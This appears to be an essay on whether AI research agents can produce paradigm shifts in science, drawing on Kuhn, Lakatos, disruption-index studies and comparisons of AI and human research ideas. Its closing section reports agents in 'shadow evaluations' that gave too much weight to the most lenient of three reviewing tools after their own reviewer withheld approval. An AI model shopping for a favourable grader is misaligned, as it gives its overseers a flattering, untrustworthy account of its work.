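Language models are harder to judge by this test because they absorb their representation from the literature instead of being given one chosen for a particular problem. Their most striking results are now in mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model showed a high order of combinational creativity when it disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, it used tools from algebraic number theory that no one had thought to apply to the problem.

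On September 8, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems by showing that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians have confidence in the result because it was formally checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that the published version narrows the original claim. Scientific American traces the approach to earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and reports an allegation from another researcher, Buckmaster, that OpenAI adopted it after learning of his own progress. If he is right, the choice of method also came from people.

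OpenAI then published 722 manuscripts on October 6 from an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claims that would be famous if correct, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient approximation, and a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis.

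Independent checking had barely begun when the manuscripts came out. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model.

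Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing solutions in the literature (eWeek, *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*). *The Refutability Gap* (2026) points out that outsiders can't search a model's training data for earlier versions of its ideas. It also warns that unpublished failures make models look better than they are, a problem that OpenAI's figure of 4,000 attempts helps with.

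A proof can be correct and new without containing a new concept. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) illustrates the difference with equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel had shown by 1824 that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves them. Some particular equations can still be solved this way, but no list of examples would have explained which. Évariste Galois attached to each equation a group of permutations of its roots and showed that a property of the group determines whether the equation can be solved. These groups were a new kind of mathematical object, which mathematicians have used ever since.

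Gangloff argues that AI systems search well among objects of a kind that somebody has already specified, but have not yet invented a new kind. As of August 2026, nearly all the headline results he knew of from self-directed systems were existence results, such as counterexamples or better constructions. The unit-distance disproof and the Navier-Stokes breakdown fit this pattern. Some of the October claims do not, because the claim that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region is about every point in that region. But one can prove a general statement with existing concepts.

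He suggests that a new concept can be recognized in practice because it is usually short and makes other results provable, whereas a counterexample tends to be long and specific to one problem. This can only be judged afterwards. If the October manuscripts contain a definition like Galois's, other mathematicians will start using it for their own problems. By October 7 they had had only one day to do so, so the release is not yet evidence either way about concepts, though it is already strong evidence about proofs if most of it survives checking.

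### Training on the past and asking for relativity

Jeannot proposes giving an AI all the scientific data available up to 1905 and seeing whether it discovers special relativity, which he calls a kind of scientific Turing test. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested similar tests. In a careful version, developers would submit their system before a committee chose the discovery. The committee would then assemble the knowledge of the period, state the problem scientists faced, and supply the results of any experiment the system requested that was possible at the time.

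The closest attempts so far have had other aims. In late 2025, a team including researchers at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models built for studying the past and trained only on text from before fixed dates, the earliest being 1913. Training text from before 1913 could have included special relativity but not the finished general theory of 1915. The models have four billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the text used to train a leading model. No model of this kind is known to have derived either theory, but a failure at that size would be very weak evidence about larger models.

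Google's Co-Scientist, a group of language-model agents that propose hypotheses, faced a less demanding version of the test. Its leading hypothesis about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria matched what a laboratory had found but not yet published. The answer could not have been in the training data, but some important parts of it were, because the same laboratory had published related work.

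Leakage is a serious problem for the historical test as well. Old books carry modern introductions, scanned documents have wrong dates, and a single later footnote could reveal the answer. The question can also leak information, since asking how the laws of motion could be reconciled with a constant speed of light points to the conflict that Einstein thought worth resolving. A committee that picks a famous breakthrough also knows there is one to find, while researchers in 1905 had many puzzles that led nowhere.

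It would also be hard to say what counts as success. The equation for time in special relativity was available before Einstein's paper:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Henri Poincaré had treated t′ as a "fictitious time", and Einstein introduced a new concept by calling it time. A model trained on texts up to 1904 might write every equation correctly and still fail to produce that concept, or might state it in one sentence among many without giving it any more weight than the others. Judges who know what Einstein concluded could easily pick out that sentence.

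### Zahavy's argument about the missing jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) argues that language models could not have invented general relativity. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction derives a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a cause or a new rule to explain something surprising. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are getting good at deduction, but lack a mechanism for abduction.

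He argues that induction would not have been enough, because Newton's theory of gravity had almost no errors to correct. Experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A program that tried to reduce prediction errors would have had little reason to change the theory of space and time, and might have added the planet instead.

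Deduction could not have supplied the starting assumptions either. Zahavy accepts that a current model, given Einstein's principles, could plausibly derive the final equations. It might also avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two years, when they rejected the right mathematical object because they wrongly believed it conflicted with Newton's law. But Einstein got the central principle by imagining what a person would feel while falling, or inside an accelerating box in space. Zahavy concludes that AI systems need simulated worlds in which they can act and run such thought experiments.

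There is a good case that Einstein used physical imagination, but it doesn't follow that every discoverer must. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes two earlier replies on this point. Zheng-Xin notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. So a second route exists, though nobody could have taken it in 1915. Farmer argues that some discoveries consist of recognizing that two known structures are the same, which requires a good way to represent them but no physical interaction.

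Balani and Panda's own counterexample is Max Planck, who needed no bodily experience to propose in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in units of E = hν. They claim that Planck made the jump because classical physics predicted infinite energy, that no data pointed towards his answer, and that language models can't make such jumps because they suffer no physical consequences for holding on to an error. The history doesn't support this very well. In October 1900 Planck found a formula that fitted new measurements of infrared radiation, and only then looked for assumptions from which he could derive it. BACON could conceivably have helped with the fitting. The episode suggests that induction can lead to such a jump by producing a successful formula that nobody yet understands.

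In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tried to make one part of the disagreement testable. They gave models incomplete mathematical structures that have an obvious completion, and added constraints that rule it out. In the simplest case, one arrow leads from a single point into an unknown set, and another leads from the set to a single point. The obvious answer is a set with one member. But the constraints allow up to three members and require an operation that moves at least one of them, undoes itself when repeated, and leaves both arrows unchanged. The set must therefore have exactly three members, one of which stays in place while the other two swap.

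Under constraints, 14 models together gave the obvious completion only once in 13,300 answers. Three of the models answered correctly in 159 of 162 trials on one group of problems. Language models can therefore abandon a default when something excludes it. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the constraints and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself which constraints mattered. The old objection to BACON therefore applies to their experiment too.

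*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) adds that laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from Co-Scientist, and it therefore treats Zahavy's limit as open to debate. The confirmed predictions show that language models can propose explanations that turn out to be true, which is evidence against a complete inability to perform abduction. But they don't show that a model can propose an explanation using concepts that biologists didn't already have.

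Zahavy restricts his remedy to the physical sciences and says that computer science may need another kind of "sense experience". His argument is also weaker for AI research than for the physics of 1907. Newton's theory had almost no visible failures, while present AI systems have many, and a researcher can test a strange idea about learning in an afternoon. An automated researcher would have plenty of errors to explain, but it would still have to recognize which ones required a new concept and which required more tuning.

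## Whether more normal science leads to paradigm shifts

Research agents have so far mostly done normal science, solving puzzles within an accepted framework. This work could still lead to paradigm shifts, because Kuhn argued that scientific revolutions grow out of normal science.

### From puzzles to crisis

Scientists doing normal science work on puzzles, which are problems that the paradigm implies have a solution. If an attempt fails, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the paradigm. But some puzzles defeat everyone, and some results contradict what the paradigm led people to expect. Kuhn called these anomalies. Researchers can live with an anomaly for decades. It tends to cause a crisis if it concerns something fundamental, blocks an application that people care about, or remains unresolved after the best people in the field have worked on it. In a crisis, researchers propose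 conflicting versions of the theory and argue about its foundations.

A crisis can end without a revolution if someone solves the problem within the existing paradigm or the field sets it aside. Kuhn thought scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another to adopt, so anomalies alone wouldn't make them abandon it.

Kuhn thought the narrowness of normal science helps people notice anomalies, because the more exactly scientists work out a paradigm, the more easily they can see where it fails. For example, an astronomer who can predict a planet's position only to within a degree won't notice an error of a tenth of a degree.

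This suggests that automated research could bring a paradigm jump sooner even if nobody told the AI systems to look for one:

1. Work within a framework produces anomalies, and more work produces them faster.
2. Researchers recognize the anomalies and don't explain them away.
3. Enough unresolved anomalies cause a crisis.
4. During the crisis, somebody finds a better framework and the field adopts it.

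A rough formula for the waiting time T shows what the argument depends on:

T = K / (λR(1 − a)) + D

Here R is the amount of research per year, λ is the number of anomalies that each unit of research turns up, and a is the share of anomalies that researchers explain away. K is the number of unresolved anomalies that sets off a crisis, and D is the time from the crisis to the adoption of a new framework. Suppose a field would take 20 years to reach a crisis and 10 more to resolve it. Ten times as much research would cut the total from 30 years to 12 if D stayed the same. But if a also rose from 50% to 95%, the total would still be 30 years, because ten times as many anomalies would turn up but the share left unresolved would fall from 50% to 5%.

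Nobody has measured these quantities, and one deep anomaly can matter more than a hundred shallow ones, but the formula shows where optimists and pessimists disagree. Optimists expect R to rise a great deal and D to fall, because AI systems could also look for the new framework. Pessimists expect a to rise.

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) give the optimists some support in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*. They argue that groups of AI agents can propose and test far more candidate theories than people can, and report that their system, Denario, identified hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity consistent. However, they expect AI to excel at exploring ideas already latent in existing knowledge (the "adjacent possible"), and think that creating new conceptual frameworks will remain a human task.

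### Explaining anomalies away

Researchers can hold on to a framework long after a striking failure, as the history of the ether shows. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it and found nothing. Djajadikerta recounts in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that many physicists concluded something was hiding the effect. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink in the direction of their motion by just enough to cancel the expected signal.

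Einstein published special relativity 18 years after Michelson and Morley's experiment, and at first his theory and Lorentz's explained the known data about equally well. Einstein's won because it led to more results, including the equivalence of mass and energy. Repeating the experiment a thousand times would have confirmed the anomaly without showing anyone what to replace the ether with.

Sometimes no anomaly appears. In the mid-nineteenth century William Farr, who believed that bad air caused disease, found that cholera deaths were lower in London districts that stood higher above the Thames. This was because higher districts were farther from contaminated river water, but the pattern also fitted his theory. Djajadikerta points out that an AI system trained on Farr's records could have predicted outbreaks better than Farr without discovering that a waterborne microorganism caused them,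 since nobody had recorded one. He warns of "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving while people lose the ability to ask new kinds of questions.

A flexible statistical model makes anomalies easier to miss. Kuhn's astronomer notices a discrepancy because it conflicts with the theory, but a large neural network is compatible with so many results that it can fit an awkward one as another pattern. Automated pipelines can also miss anomalies. Jeannot notes that if the same underlying model proposes the hypothesis, runs the experiment and checks the result, its blind spots recur at every stage. An anomaly could then be mistaken for noise at all three.

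An AI system can also record every unexplained result and return to it later, which human researchers rarely have time to do. These are reasons to expect *a* to rise, but they aren't conclusive.

### Field size and team size

If effort can entrench a framework, large fields should change less readily than small ones. Johan Chu and James Evans tested this in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that as a field publishes more papers a year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already highly cited. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year.

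Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many papers rely on the well-known ones, which makes it hard for new ideas to gain a following. This explanation depends on the limits of human attention. An AI system could read all 100,000 papers, so automated research might avoid this entrenchment, unless the system also favored well-known papers when choosing what to build on.

A second line of evidence concerns the size of teams. It relies on the disruption index, which scores a paper by how later papers cite it:

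D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F counts later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B counts those that cite both, and N_R counts those that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that later researchers almost always cited the paper without citing the work it built on. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, while a Nobel-winning paper by Kohn and Sham, which built on established theorems to calculate the behaviour of electrons, scores −0.22.

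Wu, Wang and Evans (2017; final version in *Nature*, 2019), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, applied the index to more than 40 million papers, as well as patents and software projects. As teams grew from one member to fifty, the disruption of their papers fell by 70%. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most-cited 5% of papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5%. Nearly two thirds of the effect of team size remained when the researchers compared the same authors in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject matter.

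The pattern did not hold consistently in engineering and computer science, where much of the important work appears in conference proceedings that the database leaves out. Small teams funded by major government agencies were also no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers or having to follow the funded plan might explain this. If so, a small team of AI agents with a fixed target would have no particular advantage over a large one.

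### The dispute over the index

In *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2021) applied the same index to 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010. The average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant, though total output grew enormously. If that is right, the extra normal science neither increased nor reduced the number of breakthroughs.

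*Nature* published the study in 2023, and critics soon found problems with the measure. A paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1 if anybody cites it, because N_B and N_R are both zero. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) showed that a software bug had dropped 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 from the study's charts, but not from its averages. When these papers were removed from the averages too, the decline in papers' disruptiveness almost disappeared. Holst and colleagues also looked up 100 papers that a public database listed with no references and a score of 1, and found that 93 of them did have references.

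Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline remains when papers without references are excluded. Using their critics' preferred data, they found that disruptiveness fell by 15.53 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also showed that those data included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which have no references because such works rarely cite anything. They added that several studies find disruptiveness rising in young fields, including AI.

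A more general difficulty is that reference lists have grown over the decades. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) explains that longer lists push disruption scores towards zero whatever the papers contain. A 2024 follow-up, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, adds that this can create false correlations between the scores and anything else that changes over time.

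Large teams also cite more papers. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) report in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that small teams still score higher on disruption after adjusting for the number of references, and that counting only five years of citations can hide this advantage. But Huang and Xie (2026) found the opposite in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of single-author papers. The larger teams then scored higher, with either 2 or 30 years of citations.

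Huang and Xie also propose a new index that compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. It ranks prizewinning papers above ordinary ones far more reliably than the old index, and it rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. But the new index also gives higher scores to works with more citations. Suppose that 10% of the papers citing a work also cite one of its references, and that the reference has 200 citations. The work scores 0.73 if it has 1,000 citations and 0.07 if it has 20. Prizewinning papers have many citations, which may partly explain why the index ranks them so reliably.

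The index therefore can't show whether more effort entrenches a framework. Chu and Evans's finding about the concentration of citations is more secure because it doesn't depend on such an index, but it describes how attention is distributed and doesn't show that better frameworks went undiscovered.

### AI tools and the range of topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu et al., 2024) studied what happens when scientists use AI. The researchers trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI methods and found 310,957 among 41.3 million natural science papers. A second model mapped each paper to a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. The researchers then measured how much of this space equal-sized samples of papers covered.

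Hao and colleagues found that papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than papers that didn't. Papers citing the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers crowded around popular results without building a new field together. Scientists who used AI still published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. Their best explanation for the narrowing was that AI use clusters in areas with plentiful data.

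This fits the pessimistic argument, but the study can't show that AI caused the narrowing. It mostly covers tools older than today's language models, and people used those earlier tools for analysis, not to choose questions. It also leaves out computer science. Unlike researchers in most sciences, AI researchers can generate much of their data by running experiments, so a shortage of existing data is less likely to keep them away from a new topic. Evans also co-wrote the studies on field size and team size, so the three studies are not fully independent.

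### Rare discoveries and a flood of papers

Averages may be the wrong thing to study if only a handful of discoveries change a paradigm. Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?*, call such discoveries "a tail phenomenon", meaning that they lie at the far end of a distribution. They ranked American patents by impact, novelty and disruptiveness, converted each rank to a number x between 0 and 1, and combined the three numbers with a generalized mean:

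M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + x₃^p) / 3)^(1/p)

When p = 1, M is the ordinary average, and as p becomes more negative, M approaches the smallest of the three ranks. Ashouri and colleagues chose the value of p that best identified patents by members of the National Inventor Hall of Fame. With that value, M is close to the lowest rank, so a patent with ranks of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50 scores about 0.50, although its average is 0.83. The choice of p relies on inventions that people already celebrate, and the disruptiveness rank still comes from the disputed kind of citation data, but the result makes sense. An automated laboratory that raised the impact of its work while its novelty stayed ordinary would come no closer to a paradigm shift.

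Jeannot expects automated science to be valuable, but warns that it could bring a flood of incremental results while paradigm shifts become rarer, because people optimize the systems to work within existing frameworks.

Whether shifts would become rarer depends on how much the range of ideas narrows. Suppose the originality of ideas follows a bell curve, and only ideas more than four standard deviations above the average can change a paradigm. Ten times as many ideas would bring ten times as many shifts if the spread stayed the same. If the spread also shrank by a fifth, there would be fewer than a tenth as many shifts as before. If it shrank by 4.63%, the narrowing of topics in Hao and colleagues' study, there would still be about four times as many. This is only an illustration, since breadth of topics isn't the same as originality. It suggests that a large increase in research would outweigh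 a slight narrowing but might not outweigh a moderate one.

### Whether machine learning fits Kuhn

Kuhn's examples came mostly from physics, astronomy and chemistry, and machine learning differs from them in two ways that pull in opposite directions.

The first is that researchers can compare rival methods on the same test. Kuhn thought supporters of different paradigms often disagree about which problems matter and what counts as a solution. In machine learning, two systems built on different principles can label the same photographs, and anyone can count the mistakes. A researcher can then download the better system's code and switch within weeks. This shortens D, but only once the new method does better on the old test. Until then, the test favors the established method, as it did for the research agents that had minutes or hours to raise a score.

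The other difference is that engineers can often fix a failure by training a larger model on more data. A language model that can't do arithmetic looks like an anomaly, but if the next one can, the problem was only a puzzle that more compute could solve. A crisis is unlikely while this keeps working, which is also why Alexander expects laboratories to stay with language models until scaling stops yielding worthwhile gains.

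The return of neural networks in 2012 shows how quickly a shared test can change a field. Computer vision researchers had been hand-designing the features a program looked for in an image, such as edges and textures, and training a simple classifier on them. In the annual ImageNet competition, a program made an error if the right label was missing from its five best guesses. The winners' error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, reached 15.3%, while the next-best entry was at 26.2%. Within two years nearly all the leading entries used similar networks.

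Ross Girshick and colleagues recalled in 2014 that progress in object detection had been slow between 2010 and 2012, with small gains from combining systems and varying successful methods. But few people in the field would have called this slowdown a crisis, and the rival idea was decades old. Normal science contributed mainly by building the test and the collection of photographs that let the older idea win. The shift also involved some Kuhn-loss, because researchers gave up features whose purpose they could explain and training methods that were mathematically guaranteed to find the best solution.

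The transformer fits Kuhn's account less well. Before 2017 the best translation systems were recurrent networks, which tended to lose information over long sentences. In 2014 researchers added attention to a recurrent network to help with this problem. Three years later a team at Google removed the recurrence, made attention the main part of the design, and got better translations for less training compute. Researchers had not given up on recurrent networks at the time, and Google had moved its own translation service to them only the year before.

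Optimists could argue that this is how a paradigm shifts without a crisis. Automated researchers are good at producing repairs, and a repair may occasionally make the thing it was repairing unnecessary. But the transformer was a depth 3 change, and it is unclear whether a repair to a gradient-trained network could ever make gradients unnecessary.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos explains both cases better. He thought science consists of research programmes, several of which can compete at once. Each has a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up and a protective belt of secondary assumptions that they change when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only explain failures after the fact. In physics, Lorentz and Einstein led rival programmes, and Einstein's proved more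 progressive.

On this account, neural networks were a programme that lost most of its supporters after 1969, recovered in the 1980s, fell out of favour again, and survived because a small group kept working on it. In 2012 this old programme regained the lead. In 2017 it kept its hard core, a network that learns by gradient descent, but dropped recurrence, which turned out to belong to the protective belt.

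Lakatos's ideas also help us judge the habit of answering every failure with more scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that they could forecast a larger language model's loss from the results of smaller ones. Scaling was progressive in Lakatos's sense because its predictions came true. If its supporters began to miss their forecasts and explain the misses afterwards, that would be a sign of degeneration, though not proof, and it could appear well before a crisis. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and a strict judge in 2000 might well have given up on neural networks.

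An automated laboratory that moved its compute each month to whatever scored best would have made the same mistake, refining hand-designed features efficiently but not producing AlexNet. The laboratory could instead assign a few thousand agents to unpopular programmes for years, which would cost much less than employing people.

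## Whether language-model researchers are bound to the literature they learned from

The conservatism hypothesis holds that research agents built on language models choose questions and methods closer to published work than human researchers would, even when instructed to be original. The comparison with people matters because human researchers also learn from the literature and mostly extend it. If the hypothesis is correct, a laboratory will achieve little by assigning agents to unpopular research programmes, because the agents will bring the most popular methods to every programme.

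Supporters of the hypothesis point to three possible causes: the text that models learn to predict, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and graders that reward familiar ideas.

### What each cause predicts

If nine in ten papers on a problem use method A, a model pretrained on this literature will learn to expect A about nine times in ten. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that agents will therefore favour well-known methods and highly cited papers, though it doesn't measure this. If pretraining causes this preference, models from different companies should propose similar ideas, because they learn from much the same text. They should also sometimes present published methods as new.

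A model trained only to predict the literature would still preserve its variety, however, because it would propose B one time in ten. Reinforcement learning can remove that variety. If A succeeds in 60% of trials and B in 50%, enough training can lead the model to propose A almost every time. Much of this training uses mathematics problems or programming tasks, where somebody else has chosen the question and a program can check the answer. If this training is the cause, agents should do well when they have a score to raise, but badly when they have to decide what to investigate, whether a result is good enough, or when to start again.

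A learned judge may grade answers during training, an agent may rank its own ideas, and reviewers may decide which projects continue. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which language-model reviewers, compared with experts, focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. If this grading is why models' ideas lack originality, models should be capable of more original ideas than the ones that survive selection, and using a different grader should produce them.

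### Blind comparisons of AI and human ideas

The best-known early test seemed to contradict the hypothesis. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers to write one idea each, choosing from seven topics that all involved new ways to prompt language models. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing where they came from. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas.

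The human ideas probably weren't the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues took the ideas that half of the reviewers had ranked highest and lowest, the other half agreed on which were which 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

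The agent also ran out of new ideas quickly. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated per topic were distinct, even though its prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them. A few proposals can therefore seem very novel to reviewers even when the agent's whole range is narrow.

A follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the results blind. The novelty score of the AI ideas fell from 5.78 to 4.73, while that of the human ideas stayed at about 4.9. Overall scores fell from 5.38 to 3.41 for AI ideas and from 4.60 to 3.97 for human ideas. With only 43 projects, the remaining differences between AI and human ideas were not statistically significant.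 The AI ideas' apparent advantage in novelty therefore disappeared, but the study did not show that they were less novel than the human ones.

Reviewers may have overrated the original AI proposals because they didn't recognize the sources. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts, unlike the original reviewers, to assume copying and look for it. The experts examined 50 AI-generated documents, including 36 new proposals from a reduced version of Si and colleagues' agent and ten papers by The AI Scientist. In 12 documents (24%), they found a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step, or that took a significant part from two or three without credit, and the earlier papers' authors confirmed the overlap. The figure rises to 36% if cases where those authors couldn't be reached are included. The agent's built-in check for copying had discarded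 only about 1% of its proposals.

The pretraining explanation predicts this, but Gupta and Pruthi examined no human proposals. People also reinvent published methods, and experts told to look for copying would presumably find some in their colleagues' work. The result shows that a novelty score from an ordinary review doesn't establish that an idea is new, but it isn't evidence that AI systems copy more than people do.

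### Range and choice of topics

Larger studies compare whole collections of ideas. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five kinds of agent and five language models. Each run started from five related papers, and most of the agents could search for more. The researchers mapped each idea to a list of numbers, e, much as Hao and colleagues had mapped papers. The breadth of a collection is then

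breadth = average over all pairs (i, j) of [1 − cos(e_i, e_j)]

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so a collection of identical ideas has a breadth of zero. The AI ideas had a breadth of 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers from the same areas. The AI ideas were also closer to their five starting papers, at a distance of 0.322, than later human papers that cited at least one of the five, which were at a distance of 0.410.

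The study's design partly explains the difference in distance, because the agents had to work from those five papers, while a human paper may cite one of them in passing and be about something else. The instructions also affected the result. Agents told to produce ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before" reached 0.382, most of the way from the simplest agent's 0.265 to the human figure.

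Tang and Yang also found that the average distance between ideas from two different language models was 0.570, compared with 0.599 for humans, so switching models closed only about a third of the gap. Earlier studies cited in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found substantial similarity both within and between models. Similar training text would explain this, but so would similar fine-tuning, and Tang and Yang's models all started from the same papers. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), however, describes the agents it examined as methodologically diverse.

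Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents propose the research that people go on to do. They gave agents literature published up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of AI, and compared them with papers from January to August 2026. A language model judged whether a proposal and a paper shared a problem, a motivation, an approach or a research plan. On average, the agents' proposals matched the new papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another.

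When agents could choose freely, they worked on few topics. In the area of automated research, the human papers covered 200 tasks, while an equal number of proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, covered 36. Showing the agents which directions were already crowded raised their count only to 39. Assigning them topics raised it to 125, and also letting them read one another's proposals raised it to 192. Their narrow choice of topics was therefore largely a default that a few instructions could change.

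The agents' choice of method was harder to change. Even with assigned topics, they rarely arrived at the approaches that people took. For example, mixture-of-experts models lose time when they have to fetch experts from slower memory. To reduce this delay, a human team retrained the router to favour experts it had recently used. One AI proposal left the model unchanged and added a system to predict which experts it would need. A second AI proposal did retrain the router, so the agents could sometimes reach the human approach.

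These results don't fit the simplest version of the hypothesis. An agent that only continued the literature should predict the field's next steps fairly well, and these agents didn't. The AI proposals that matched no human paper weren't obviously good either. Eleven reviewers, who weren't told the sources, rated these proposals' expected success at 47 out of 100, compared with 72 for human papers that no proposal had matched. The comparison favours the papers somewhat, since researchers can drop a failing approach before they publish. The reviewers also judged 86% of the AI proposals to be AI-generated, which may have affected their scores.

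### The shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) reported the first "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the main question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Personas paper asked how the personalities that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The TabPFN paper asked how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data the model was built to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, a computer, access to the open web, $3,000 of credit for its own use of the model, and separate credit for graphics processors.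 The six days included a one-day extension, granted after the agents submitted drafts they rated below the standard for acceptance.

The authors found both agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

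The agents then committed much too early. The Personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It tested one, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after about five hours. When its main claim later failed a test, it turned the project into a study of a negative result. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches in small experiments with artificial changes to the data, and rejected all of them within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it began arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

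Both agents could have started again. They had time left, finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and could create assistants that knew nothing about the failed attempts. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools.

The authors rejected both papers:

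| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Originality was one paper's highest score and tied for the other's highest. This counts against the conservatism hypothesis, at least as a claim about first ideas. The agents started roughly where the human experts had, then abandoned their most ambitious ideas on weak evidence. The reinforcement learning explanation fits this best, because tasks with checkable answers give a model little practice in deciding whether a failed experiment refuted an idea or tested it badly. Pretraining may also contribute, since published papers rarely describe the months spent on dead ends.

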